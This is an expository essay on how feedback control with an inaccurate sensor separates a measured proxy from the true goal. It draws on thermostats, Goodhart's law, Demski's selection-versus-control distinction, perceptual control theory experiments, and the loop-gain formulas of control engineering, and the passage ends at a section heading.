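# How feedback control of a sensed variable separates the proxy from the goal

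## Feedback loops, sensors and two kinds of optimisation

Feedback control means measuring what a system is doing and using the measurement to decide what to do to it next. Thermostats control the temperature of houses this way, cruise control holds a car's speed, and the pancreas keeps blood sugar roughly constant. Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, call this a closed loop, because the controller affects the system and the system, through the measurement, affects the controller. An oven on a timer runs in open loop, because it heats for forty minutes regardless of how cooked the roast is.

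A feedback controller acts only on its measurement, which is a proxy for the quantity people built it to control. The two usually agree well enough. But according to a large literature, most of it on Goodhart's law, proxies become less reliable when someone puts pressure on them, and a feedback loop does this continuously. Whether the constant pressure makes the problem worse depends on how the loop works.

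### Once round a thermostat

*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini's textbook, begins with a house, a gas furnace and a thermostat. It is 50°F outside. At 6 a.m. the thermostat's setting steps up from 55°F to 65°F, the gas valve opens, and the furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it. The valve closes once the room is slightly warmer than the setting and opens again once the room has cooled to slightly below it.

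The temperature that the occupants care about is the true state, x. The sensor in the thermostat gives a reading, y, and the difference between the two is the sensor error, e, so that y = x + e. The occupants choose the reference, r, also called the setpoint. The controller subtracts the reading from the reference and works the furnace accordingly; heat flows into the house, the true state moves, the reading moves with it, and the loop closes. One more quantity belongs to the house and the weather: the undisturbed level, d, which is the temperature the house would settle at if the controller did nothing. ("Undisturbed" here means undisturbed by the controller. Wind, sun and open doors, which engineers call disturbances, all work by shifting d.)

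Sensor error can occur even when the instrument works correctly. Franklin and his co-authors note that occupants may want to control the temperature of the whole house, but the thermostat hangs in one room. If it is set to 68°F and is near a roaring fire in the living room, someone working in the study can still be uncomfortably cold. One of the three co-authors has this problem at home because new ovens were installed against the wall behind the thermostat. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the study gets very cold. Save on Energy's *The best thermostat placement for energy efficiency* warns householders against placing thermostats in direct sunlight or near windows, doors and air vents for the same reason.

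The remaining term is loop gain, L, the strength with which the loop corrects a given difference between reference and reading. A household furnace is either on or off and has no single gain, so engineers do their first calculations on a proportional controller, whose push grows in step with the difference. Its loop gain is how hard the controller pushes per degree of difference, multiplied by how many degrees each unit of push produces. In *Feedback control systems*, a lecture for engineering students, Boyd gives the example of an electrically heated plate. If the designer sets the heater power for a 70°F room and the room is really at 65°F, the plate ends up 5 degrees too cold. Feedback with a loop gain of 10 reduces the error to 0.45 degrees, because the loop divides it by 1 + L. In the textbook's cruise control, the loop gain is 100, and a 1% slope that would have slowed the car by 5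 miles an hour slows it by only about 0.05. Designers can't raise the gain indefinitely, because past some point most real loops become unstable, as a public-address system does when it squeals.

Both calculations assume that the sensor is exact. Feedback can work despite a lot of ignorance about the plate or the car, but it depends on accurate measurement. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* illustrates this with a pile of rocks. Someone who weighs every rock, enters the masses in a spreadsheet and chooses from the spreadsheet can go wrong if the scale drifts, an entry is corrupted or the rocks are mixed up. Someone who compares the rocks directly on a balance needs only the balance to work. Feedback controllers resemble the second person, in that many of them perform well with a wrong model of the system if the sensor is sound.

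### The reading gap and the goal shortfall

If the sensor is not quite accurate, "the gap between proxy and goal" can mean either the reading gap, y − x, which is the reading minus the true state, or the goal shortfall, which is the distance between the true state and what people wanted. Writers on proxies easily confuse the two. A thermometer that always reads 2 degrees high has a reading gap of 2 degrees even when the room is at the temperature people wanted and the goal shortfall is zero.

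Let the occupants want 68°F and set the reference to 68°F, unaware of the fault, and let the equipment both heat and cool in proportion to the difference it detects. The house then settles where

x = d + L(r − y).

Putting y = x + 2 into this and solving for x gives

x = (d + L(r − 2)) / (1 + L).

The table shows the house on a cold day and a mild day. Without the equipment, the house would be at 46°F on the cold day and exactly 68°F on the mild day. The last row is for integral action, a form of control that keeps adding correction until the reading equals the reference.

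| Loop gain | Cold day: reading | Cold day: true temperature | Cold day: shortfall | Mild day: reading | Mild day: true temperature | Mild day: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 48 | 46 | 22 | 70 | 68 | 0 |
| 1 | 58 | 56 | 12 | 69 | 67 | 1 |
| 9 | 66 | 64 | 4 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 1.8 |
| 99 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 2.2 | 68.02 | 66.02 | 1.98 |
| Integral action | 68 | 66 | 2 | 68 | 66 | 2 |

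The reading gap is 2 degrees in every row on both days. On the cold day, stronger control is nearly all benefit and takes the house from 22 degrees short of the target to 2. On the mild day, the house starts at the right temperature and the controller moves it off target, by a little at low gain and by almost the full 2 degrees at high gain. An occupant who watches only the display sees the reading approach 68 on both days and can't tell whether the controller is helping. The loop holds its reading steady, and it holds the true state steady only as far as the reading tracks it. Perceptual control theory builds its account of human and animal behaviour on this observation.

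So the claim that pressure on a proxy widens the gap is false for this thermostat if "gap" means the reading gap. If it means the goal shortfall, the claim is false on the cold day and true on the mild day, when the shortfall stops growing at 2 degrees.

So far we have assumed that the sensor's error is fixed. But if a thermostat is above a heating vent, its error depends on what the controller does, because warm air blows over it whenever the furnace runs. People can also change the error deliberately. Franklin and his co-authors retell a story, possibly invented, about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer's reading below 300 degrees. During an inspection, the supervisor noticed that the batch was dangerously hot and found the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap. The worker was acting on the sensor, which means changing the reading by affecting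 the measurement instead of the thing measured. The textbook's moral is that automatic control is sometimes better than manual control. One might equally conclude that the worker did exactly as instructed, since the instruction covered only the thermometer's reading.

### Selection and control

Thermostats are an unusual example of proxy failure. Most discussions of the subject are about somebody scoring a set of candidates (job applicants, designs, answers from a language model) and keeping the one with the highest score. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argued that the word "optimisation" covers both this kind of selection and the control a thermostat performs, and that people reason badly when they conflate the two.

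Demski illustrates selection with simulated annealing, a computer search that proposes a candidate solution, scores it, proposes a variation, and repeats this for as long as it is allowed to run. Such a process can try any candidate and score it directly. The quality of a candidate does not depend on which others came before it, and only the final output matters. Demski illustrates control with a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and actuators and flies one path. It gets partial feedback during the flight and full feedback only on the one outcome it reaches, too late to use it. Each correction affects both the result and which corrections remain possible.

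The two also differ in how an observer could measure their success. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed measuring optimisation by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski notes that this is fairly objective for selection, because an observer can inspect the candidates and the scoring rule, and compare the winner with a candidate drawn at random. The missile took one path, so any comparison needs a judgement about paths it might have taken. The comparison is easier for a thermostat, because anyone can find the undisturbed level by switching off the furnace and waiting.

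Demski describes selection and control as two clusters and says he has no precise formal statement of the difference. He tries several definitions and finds a counterexample to each. Perfect feedback doesn't distinguish selection from control, because a thermostat with a flawless thermometer is still a controller, and training a neural network by gradient descent is still a search even though its feedback is imperfect. Control also doesn't require earlier choices to change later ones. A gambler playing a row of slot machines with fixed odds doesn't change those odds, but wins or loses real money on every pull, and Demski counts this as control. He prefers to say that selection resembles an offline algorithm, where only the end result matters, and control an online one, where each outcome matters as it comes. But natural selection, which he regards as selection, looks more like an online process.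 One reader of the post doubted that natural selection belongs in the selection cluster at all, because the organisms produced in earlier rounds make up much of the environment in which later ones compete.

Each kind of optimisation can also contain the other. A chess program is a controller, because it plays one game in which every move counts, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones. According to Demski, putting a search inside is the best known way to build a very powerful controller. Engineers also often find good controllers by searching among designs. This makes the two kinds harder to compare, because a controller with a search inside can have the problems of both. At every step it picks the option that scores best on its internal model, then acts on the world and reads its sensors again.

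A clear comparison of selection and control therefore needs simple examples. The simplest example of selection is what Demski calls a filter, a single pass that accepts some candidates and rejects the others. Best-of-n is a filter that draws n candidates at random, scores each once and keeps the top scorer. The simplest example of control is a thermostat, which does no search. Training a learning system against a score falls between the two, because the system corrects itself over thousands of steps, as a control loop does, but its designers may care only about the final system.

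### "For control purposes"

The economist Charles Goodhart proposed Goodhart's law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in a paper on British monetary management. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as containing the first reference to the law, which states that "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) attributes the best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1997 restatement by Marilyn Strathern. Her version applies to an exam or a hiring score as well as to a central bank. Goodhart's is on the control side of Demski's distinction because it concerns only a regularity that somebody is using to steer.

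Goodhart's 1975 sentence is weak as a theory of feedback, though. In an encyclopedia entry reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and prompted by the failure of monetary targets in the early 1970s. The mechanism he gives there is that people change their behaviour when the authorities change the rules, which differs from a thermometer reading high. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) quotes the sentence and gives a formal model, but the model covers a single round and has no continuing feedback loop. In it, a statistician publishes a prediction formula, and the people it will score alter their measured characteristics, at some loss to themselves, to get a more favourable prediction.

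*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. A thermostat can meet that definition while working well. Without heating, the reading and the true temperature rise and fall together with the weather. Under tight control, the reading stays at 68 all winter, so it no longer correlates with the true temperature, yet the reading gap is unchanged and the occupants are warm. A lost correlation is therefore poor evidence of harm when a feedback loop is running, and the two gaps have to be measured directly.

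Mathematical work on Goodhart's law has mostly started from selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) defines the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + ξ, which is equivalent to y = x + e, and analyses how goal and measure are related among the candidates with the highest values of M. The paper also suggests that a strong form of the law, in which the goal gets worse as the measure improves among those top scorers, may apply to nearly any algorithm that modifies the complex environment it works in. This conjecture extends a model of selection to feedback loops, and the example of the thermostat on a cold day is reason enough to check it.

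Does a feedback loop separate the proxy from the goal faster than a filter's single choice does? Testing this requires care with units, because pressure on a filter comes from the number of candidates, while pressure in a loop comes from its gain or running time, and there is no obvious way to convert between them. But one can give both processes the same faulty measure, increase the pressure on each, and measure the reading gap and the goal shortfall.

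## Experiments on people and animals

A thermostat whose sensor reads 2 degrees high brings its reading to the setpoint but leaves the house 2 degrees too cold. According to perceptual control theory, people and animals similarly act to keep some perception at a value set inside them, and their other effects on the world are by-products. William Powers published the theory in 1973, in the book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* and in a *Science* article that summarizes it as "To behave is to control perception." *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989) reprints the article.

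If Powers was right, an animal with a faulty sense should work hard to put the world in the wrong state, and it should not be able to detect the error through that sense. Experimenters can test this by interfering with the sense.

### Acts and results

Powers starts from the everyday observation that animals produce the same result with different movements. A pigeon that has learned to walk in a figure eight places its feet differently on every circuit, and if someone tips the cage its steps change even more, but the figure stays the same. A rat that has learned to press a lever when a light comes on moves right if it is to the left of the lever and left if it is to the right. The behaviourists, who explained behaviour as learned responses to stimuli, said small differences in the animal's starting position acted as extra cues and adjusted the response. Powers doubted this, partly because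 muscles tire, so the same nerve signal doesn't always produce the same movement. Animals also succeed in new situations, where they have had no chance to learn any cues.

Powers's alternative is a feedback loop like the thermostat's. The reading, y, is the result as the animal senses it, and the reference, r, is inside the animal. Engineers give their machines an input that lets a user set r, but animals have no such input, so an outsider can only infer r from what the animal keeps constant.

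Rats working for heat behave roughly as this predicts. Purdue University Fort Wayne's *Weiss and Laties (1961)* describes an experiment in which rats in the cold could press a lever to switch on a heat lamp briefly. Most of them hunkered down and shivered for several hours before pressing it. When the experimenters made the lamp stronger, the rats pressed less often. This makes sense if the rats were controlling their warmth and pressing was only a means of staying warm.

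The same reasoning predicts how fast a rat will press a lever for food. Suppose a rat keeps its supply at 10 pellets an hour and each pellet takes 5 presses. It will press 50 times an hour. If the requirement doubles to 10 presses per pellet, it will press 100 times. If the experimenter then adds 4 free pellets an hour, the rat needs only 6 more and will press 60 times, and at 10 free pellets it will stop. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) derives this pattern for an ideal controller and says that it fits experimenters' observations that animals press faster when food requires more presses and press less when some food is free. He adds that on extreme schedules the effort itself would disturb the result.

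Effects that never return to the animal's senses play no part in the loop, and Powers calls them "irrelevant side effects". Though irrelevant to the controller, they may matter a great deal to somebody else. Powers points out that an engineer who wants a useful control system has to make its input depend strictly on the effect the user cares about and protect it from every other influence.

### The test for the controlled variable

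A theory that every organism is controlling something could explain any behaviour, unless there were a way to find out what is being controlled. Powers's method for finding out is the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses which variable the organism is controlling, picks a small disturbance that ought to move it, and uses physics to predict how far it would move if nothing were controlling it. The experimenter then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves about as far as predicted, the guess was wrong, and the experimenter tries another definition of the variable. If it moves much less, something is opposing the disturbance. The last step is to block the organism's view of the variable, which should end the control.

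Powers's *Science* article describes a soldier standing at attention with one arm straight down. A sideways force of 1 kilogram should lift a limp arm to about 30 degrees from the vertical. In Powers's illustration the arm moves only 1 degree, so the soldier is controlling its position. Then someone orders him to point at a passing helicopter. He still resists a brief push on the arm, but over several seconds the arm swings steadily upward and sideways, so he can't be controlling only its position. If the pilot moves the helicopter, the soldier's arm follows it and the angle between arm and target stays near zero. Powers concludes that there are two loops, and that the pointing loop works by changing the reference of the arm-position loop.

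His laboratory experiments used a simpler task. A practised subject moved a handle to try to keep a short bar of light on a screen, the cursor, level with a row of dots. A computer added a slowly varying random disturbance, so the cursor's position was always the handle's contribution plus the disturbance. In runs of about a minute, the cursor typically stayed within about 2% of full scale of its target. The handle moved as the mirror image of the disturbance, and the correlation between them was normally above 0.99 in magnitude. Subjects could sense the disturbance only through the cursor, yet the cursor's correlation with the handle was normally below 0.1. Someone using the usual statistics to find the cause of the handle movements would have ruled out the cursor, the only thing the subject was responding to. Richard Marken's online demonstration, *Nature of Control*, lets anyone try a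 version of the task, and a simple feedback model reproduces a skilled player's mouse movements with a correlation of around 0.99.

In another experiment, Powers put four cursors on the screen, each with its own disturbance, and one handle moved all four. Subjects chose one cursor and held it steady while the other three wandered. They lost control of the chosen cursor when the experimenter covered it with a strip of cardboard, but covering any of the others made no difference.

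Powers estimated his subjects' loop gain at 30 or more. To see what the test can and can't show, suppose a subject with a gain of exactly 30 wants the cursor at zero. If the computer pushes the cursor up by 31 millimetres, the loop divides the push by 1 + 30, so the cursor ends up 1 millimetre high and the handle movement cancels the other 30 millimetres. If there is no push, but a fault in the screen shows the cursor 31 millimetres above its true position, the subject pulls it down until it appears 1 millimetre high. Its true position is then 30 millimetres too low.

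| Disturbance | Quantity | Predicted movement without control (mm) | Movement with control (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push on the cursor | True position | 31 up | 1 up |
| Push on the cursor | Displayed position | 31 up | 1 up |
| Fault in the screen | True position | 0 | 30 down |
| Fault in the screen | Displayed position | 31 up | 1 up |

An experimenter can use the screen fault to determine whether the subject is controlling the true position or the displayed one, but not the push, because it moves both together. Without control, the fault would have left the true position unchanged, but the subject has moved it 30 millimetres off target.

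In his tracking experiments, Powers only disturbed the cursor's position. He treated the position recorded by the computer as equivalent to what the subject saw, reasoning that nothing between the screen and the subject's eyes distorted it. His results are therefore very good evidence that people control something they can see, but they don't show whether people control the cursor's perceived position or its actual one.

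### Control blindness

Onlookers are bad at guessing what someone is controlling without a test. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed people a 32-second video of two pens pulling on a knotted pair of rubber bands over a whiteboard. The person on the right moved one pen around. The person on the left, a volunteer, had been told to keep the knot over a dot, which required moving the other pen equally far in the opposite direction. The volunteer's pen drew something that looked a little like two kangaroos boxing. The viewers had to say what the volunteer had been told to do.

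None of the 102 visitors to university open days in the first study gave the right answer, and 96 of them named a side effect, such as drawing a picture or copying the other person. In an online study, 26 of the 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before (13%) got it right. In a third study, the researchers told 40 people to watch the knot and 39 to watch the volunteer's pen. Five people in the knot group and four in the pen group gave the right answer. The researchers conclude that inattention doesn't explain the mistake, but the knot group rated the time they had spent looking at the knot at only 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the instruction only partly directed their attention. The blindness is mostly a failure to think of the answer, since about two-thirds or more of the viewers in the first two studies found it believable once they heard it.

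The people in those studies only watched. In a follow-up, described in the University of Manchester's *Theories underpinning psychological practice ‘wrong’*, 164 participants worked in pairs, and one of each pair, the actor, used a mouse to keep a cursor inside a circle at the bottom of a screen. The computer pushed the cursor along an upside-down mirror image of the word "hello". To cancel the push, the actor had to write "hello" the right way round with the mouse, which left a trace of the word at the top of the screen. Most actors didn't realise they had written anything, and most of the observers beside them didn't realise the actors were trying to keep a cursor on target.

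"Hello" appeared because it was outside what the actors were controlling. Their readings were accurate, so this is a different problem from sensor error. A controller can hold an accurate reading exactly where it should be and still have large effects on things it doesn't measure, possibly without the controller or a casual observer noticing.

The rubber-band study also contains some evidence about sensor error. Willett and colleagues fitted a feedback model of the volunteer to the pen movements in the video. With the knot's target set exactly on the dot, the model's pen movements differed from the real ones by 7%. When the researchers fitted the target position as well, it came out slightly to one side of the dot, and the error fell to 3%. They attribute this to parallax, because the volunteer saw the board at an angle from which the knot looked as if it was over the dot when it was actually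 to the side. If so, the volunteer was controlling the perceived distance and getting the real one slightly wrong. But this is an inference from a fitted number for one volunteer, and a volunteer who was content to hold the knot slightly off the dot would have made the same pen movements.

That ambiguity is general. An ideal controller brings y to r, and since y = x + e, the true state settles at r − e. A sensor that reads 2 too high therefore has the same effect as a reference that is 2 too low, and nobody can tell them apart from where x settles alone. People who know about a sensor's error can compensate by shifting the reference. Powers gives the example of a navigator at the helm who remembers that magnetic north is some way west of true north, and holds the compass reading several degrees east of the intended course.

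### Does "control of perception" add anything?

One could object that organisms mostly have good senses, so keeping a perception steady also keeps the thing perceived steady. On this view, the soldier does control his arm, and the rat does control its warmth. Powers partly agrees, writing twice in the *Science* article that the outside quantity stays under control as long as the sensor's properties don't change. He thinks we can usually assume that they don't.

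The objection holds for most ordinary behaviour, where the two descriptions make the same predictions. But when somebody disturbs the sensor, the predictions differ, as the second half of the table shows, so only one description can be right.

Wilson (2016) accepts the feedback loop but argues, in *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory*, that the theory has no account of what information the senses can get from the world, and so gives no guidance on which perception an organism is controlling in a given task. For example, people who move their hands in an alternating rhythm tend to slip into moving them symmetrically as they speed up, and Marken's model of the task doesn't reproduce this. Wilson thinks Marken built the model to control the wrong variables. Marken replied in the comments that the test exists to find the right variables, and challenged Wilson to produce a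 working model of the same experiment. Wilson's complaint is fair as a point about prediction, because researchers have to discover which reading an organism controls, whereas a thermostat has one sensor that anyone can point to.

### Disturbing the sensor

The simplest way to disturb a human sensor is to falsify what people see of their own movements. Fourneret and Jeannerod had people draw a line to a target with their hand out of sight, while a computer displayed the line veering to one side. People corrected the displayed line by moving their hand to the other side, mostly without knowing it. In a tracking task, Knoblich and Kircher found that people compensated for a change in the link between hand and screen well before they noticed any change. In both experiments, the display stayed on course while the hand went off course, as in the bottom half of the table.

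Physiologists have also manipulated the sense of temperature. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, contains cells that respond to their own temperature, and it helps to coordinate shivering, panting and blood flow to the skin. An experimenter can implant a thermode, a fine probe that warms or cools the tissue around it, to change the sensed temperature without first changing the body's temperature. In early experiments covered in a 1969 review by Spector, a probe at 42°C or above made the animal's body temperature fall below normal, and a probe at 33°C or below produced a fever. Macmillan Learning's *Figure 29.13 The Hypothalamus Regulates Body Temperature* describes a later experiment on ground squirrels, in which water flowing through implanted tubes set the temperature of the hypothalamus. The squirrels produced more heat when it was cooled and less when it was warmed.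 These animals began with a healthy body temperature, and their own regulation moved it away from normal.

Animals also act on the false reading when they control their temperature through behavior. In 1964, Satinoff cooled the hypothalamus in rats that could press a lever for heat. The rats pressed it and warmed themselves although their bodies were not cold. Adair and colleagues reported in 1970 that squirrel monkeys chose cooler air when the experimenters warmed the hypothalamus, and warmer air when they cooled it. These animals worked to push their body temperature away from normal, so it is hard to describe them as controlling their true body temperature.

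Animals sense temperature through the skin as well as the hypothalamus. A Columbia University teaching slide summarises an experiment in which animals pressed a button for cool air. They pressed more in a warmer room, changes in hypothalamic temperature also raised or lowered the rate, and the two effects appeared to add together. An accurate second sensor reduces the error caused by a faulty one. If the animal weights brain and skin equally and the brain sensor reads 2 degrees high, the combined reading is 1 degree high. An ideal controller would then leave the body 1 degree too cold instead of 2.

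A thermode can do more harm than a fixed error would, because it tends to hold the tissue near the temperature the experimenter has chosen. So when the animal cools its body, the brain sensor's reading hardly falls. If that were the only sensor and the loop had integral action, the animal would go on cooling itself until it could cool no further. In a real animal, signals from the skin and other sensors oppose the cooling. A sensor with a constant error makes any feedback loop miss its goal by a limited amount, but a sensor that has stopped responding can make the gap keep growing.

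The brain experiments have their own weakness because heat spreads. Spector notes that some thermodes had no insulation along the shank, so they also warmed or cooled the tissue above the tip. Satinoff and others added insulation, but nobody knew how much heat still passed through it. The results are therefore better evidence about the direction in which animals respond than about exactly which cells are the sensor. Only the direction matters for the dispute over perception and the world, and it is consistent across several species.

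The experimenter chose the size of the sensor's error in all of these studies. The experiments can therefore show what a person or animal is controlling, but not how fast the gap between the proxy and the goal grows when a control loop runs for a long time or pushes harder. Measuring that growth requires an error that is free to change by itself.

### Sensors that adapt

The body senses blood pressure, for example, through baroreceptors, which are nerve endings in the walls of the large arteries near the heart and in the neck. They fire faster when high pressure stretches the wall, and the brain responds by slowing the heart and relaxing the blood vessels, which brings the pressure back down. This works well against sudden changes, such as those from standing up. But if the pressure stays high for days, the receptors adapt and fire less at the same pressure. In 1956, McCubbin, Green and Page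 recorded from these nerves in dogs with chronic hypertension and found that the receptors had shifted to a higher range of pressures.

Suppose a healthy animal's average pressure is 100 millimetres of mercury and its receptors read it correctly. Kidney disease raises the pressure to 140. At first the reading is also 140, and the reflex opposes the rise. If the receptors then adapt completely, the reading drifts back to 100 while the true pressure stays at 140. The reading gap has grown from zero to −40, and the reflex now resists changes from the high pressure as if it were normal. If a drug lowers the pressure to 120, the reading falls to 80 and the reflex pushes the pressure back up until the receptors adapt again.

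The reading gap grows with time here because the receptors adapt to sustained stretch. The reflex didn't cause this, since the kidneys raised the pressure and the receptors would have adapted whether or not the brain was using their signals. Adaptation also stops once the reading is back at its usual level, which limits the gap. Control itself could widen the reading gap only if the sensor's error depended on what the controller does, as it does in a thermostat above a heating vent.

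## Control theory of sensor error

When blood-pressure receptors adapt, the reflex that relies on them regulates pressure around the wrong level. The loop gain determines how far a faulty reading can move the true state from its target, and for a simple loop a short formula gives the exact distance.

### The loop equation

A proportional thermostat settles where x = d + L(r − y). Substituting y = x + e, with any error e in place of the earlier 2 degrees, gives

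x = (Lr + d − Le) / (1 + L).

The equation is easier to interpret as a weighted average:

x = d × 1/(1 + L) + (r − e) × L/(1 + L).

The room temperature is a weighted average of d, the temperature with the equipment off, and r − e, the temperature at which the faulty sensor would read exactly r. Raising the gain moves the room temperature closer to r − e, though it never gets there at any finite gain. At a gain of 9, it is nine-tenths of the way from d to r − e.

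Control engineers call these weights the sensitivity function, S, and the complementary sensitivity function, T. Schuster (2020), in *Classical Feedback Control*, derives the same equation for a general plant, with the sensor's error multiplied by −T. The textbook chapter *Controller Design* uses separate symbols for the real process variable and the sensor's signal, and gives the effect of measurement noise on each. With process P and controller C, the loop gain is PC. Noise is multiplied by 1/(1 + PC) in the sensor's signal and by −PC/(1 + PC) in the real variable. At a loop gain of 99, a sensor error of 1 degree therefore raises the reading by 0.01 degrees and lowers the true temperature by 0.99 degrees.

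The gap between the reading and the room temperature is still 1 degree, and it would be the same at any gain unless the controller's own actions changed e. High gain brings the reading close to the setpoint, which leaves the room temperature off by about e. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists only two bad properties of feedback: it can cause instability, and it feeds measurement noise into the system.

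### When more gain helps

Subtracting r from both sides of the loop equation gives the shortfall with its sign:

x − r = (d − r) × 1/(1 + L) − e × L/(1 + L).

The difference between the true value and the reference is d − r with the equipment off and approaches −e as the gain rises. The table gives this difference for a room with a reference of 20°C, a sensor that reads 2 degrees high, and equipment that can heat and cool. A negative value means the room is too cold.

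| Loop gain | Cold day (d = 10) | Mild day (d = 19.5) | Warm day (d = 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | −10 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 0.5 | −7.33 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −4.67 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 9 | −2.8 | −1.85 | −1.7 |
| 99 | −2.08 | −1.99 | −1.97 |
| Limit | −2 | −2 | −2 |

As in the earlier house, more gain helps on the cold day and hurts on the mild day, where it now raises the error from half a degree to 2 degrees. The warm day is different because a gain of 0.5 happens to bring the room to exactly the target of 20. The reading settles at 22, and the equipment cools the room by half of the 2-degree difference. More gain cools the room too much, and at a gain of 2 the room is as far off target as it was with the equipment off.

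In general, if d and r − e are on the same side of the target, more gain helps when the sensor's error is smaller than the shortfall without control and hurts when it is larger. If they are on opposite sides, the best gain is (d − r)/e. This formula isn't useful for tuning a thermostat, because anyone who knew e could subtract it from the reading.

With a constant sensor error, the shortfall is a weighted average of the undisturbed shortfall and the error, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, whatever the controller's gain.

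### Random errors and the best gain

Designers rarely know d or e in advance, but they may know roughly how much each varies. Suppose that d varies around r with variance Vd, e varies around zero with variance Ve, and the two are independent. Suppose also that both change slowly compared with the loop, so the room can settle after each change. The following results are derived here from the loop equation under those assumptions rather than quoted from a textbook.

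Since d and e are independent, their variances add after each is multiplied by the square of its weight:

variance of x = (Vd + L²Ve) / (1 + L)².

The variance of x is smallest at L = Vd/Ve, where its derivative with respect to L is zero. The best gain is therefore higher when the weather varies more relative to the sensor's error. At that gain, the variance of x is VdVe/(Vd + Ve), which is smaller than either Vd or Ve. Statisticians use the same weights to average two independent measurements of different precision.

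The reading and the true state also have a covariance, which works out at

(Vd − LVe) / (1 + L)².

The correlation between the reading and the true state is positive at low gain, zero at L = Vd/Ve, and negative at higher gains. The gain that makes the correlation zero is also the one that keeps the true state closest to target.

The next table applies both formulas to a sensor whose error has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. In the changeable climate, the undisturbed temperature has a standard deviation of 6 degrees, so the best gain is 9. In the steady climate, it has a standard deviation of 1 degree, so the best gain is 0.25. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the true temperature, and "correlation" is the correlation between the reading and the true temperature.

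| Loop gain | Changeable climate: spread | Changeable climate: correlation | Steady climate: spread | Steady climate: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 6.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 4.82 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.80 | 1.12 | −0.60 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 0 | 1.80 | −0.87 |
| 99 | 1.98 | −0.29 | 1.98 | −0.89 |

Setting the gain far too high does little harm in the changeable climate, where the spread only rises from 1.90 towards 2. In the steady climate, it more than doubles the spread, and any gain above two-thirds is worse for the occupants than switching the equipment off. High gain is therefore safe when the sensor is much more reliable than the variable being controlled.

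With the equipment off, a high reading usually means a warm room. Under tight control, the weather has little effect on the room, and most of the remaining variation comes from the controller's responses to sensor error. When the sensor starts to read high, the controller cools the room until the reading is nearly back at the reference. The reading is then slightly high while the room is cold, which is why the correlations are negative.

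This also explains why the correlation is zero at the best gain. If a high reading still meant that the room was too warm on average, cooling harder in response would bring the room closer to target. If it meant that the room was too cold on average, the controller would already be overreacting. Changing L would therefore help unless a high reading indicated neither.

When this loop is working as well as it can, the correlation between the thermostat's reading and the true temperature therefore collapses completely, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a Goodhart effect. An inspector who compared the thermostat with an accurate thermometer every day for a year and found no correlation might throw the thermostat away. In the changeable climate, removing it would raise the typical error from 1.9 degrees to 6.

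### Friedman's thermostat

In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good one. To keep prices stable, the Federal Reserve has to change the quantity of money to offset changes in output and in velocity (the rate at which money changes hands). While velocity was rising, from 1988 to 1997, the Fed held money growth down to 3.2% a year. When velocity fell, it raised money growth to 7.5%. Inflation stayed fairly low and stable throughout. Someone who looked only at money and inflation in those years could conclude that money has no effect on prices, though Friedman believed the opposite.

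This statistical lesson comes from a 2012 blog post by the economist Nick Rowe, not from Friedman's article. Durusau (2012), in *…Milton Friedman’s thermostat [Perils of Observation]* quotes the post at length. Rowe imagines a passenger who knows nothing about cars watching a skilled driver hold a constant speed on a hilly road. The pedal and the road go up and down while the speed stays the same, so the passenger could easily decide that neither pedals nor hills affect speed. Rowe adds that a regression on both variables doesn't help, because the pedal position follows the hills exactly. Watching a clumsy driver doesn't help either, because the variation in speed then reflects the driver's mistakes. The idea is older than the thermostat comparison and seems to have been used first against Friedman himself. According to Peston (1972), in *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments*,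 Kareken and Solow had argued against Friedman that perfectly successful monetary policy would show zero correlation with economic activity.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, measured the effect in a simulation of an integrating controller, which changes its output at a rate proportional to the difference between reference and reading. A random disturbance acted on the controlled quantity for 1,000 simulated seconds, and the controller reduced the resulting variation by a factor of about 23. The controller's output directly affected the controlled quantity, yet the correlation between the two was 0.002. The output and the disturbance, which were linked only through that quantity, had a correlation of −0.999.

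The figure is near zero because, over a long run, any quantity that stays within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change. A child's swing, for example, passes the bottom going forwards as often as backwards. In an integrating controller with a fixed reference, the reading sets the rate at which the output changes, so the reading and the output can't correlate. In a purely proportional controller, the output is a fixed multiple of the difference between the reference and the reading, so it correlates perfectly with that difference. But when control is good, the difference is so small that a little noise can hide the relationship. In another of Kennaway's simulations, an observer could measure 90% of the variation in the disturbance. The output plus the whole disturbance equalled the controlled quantity exactly, but the output plus the measurable part had a correlation of only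 0.13 with that quantity.

Kennaway's simulated sensors were exact, so these results are about the correlation between a controller's action and its effect. Losing the correlation between the reading and the true state requires sensor error. In practice, both correlations are often lost together. In Kennaway's example, a candle near a thermostat leaves the rest of the room cold, as the living-room fire did. Someone who noticed that the furnace ran less whenever the candle was lit might look for a device that detects candles, but there is only a temperature sensor, which the candle causes to read too high.

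### Fast errors and slow errors

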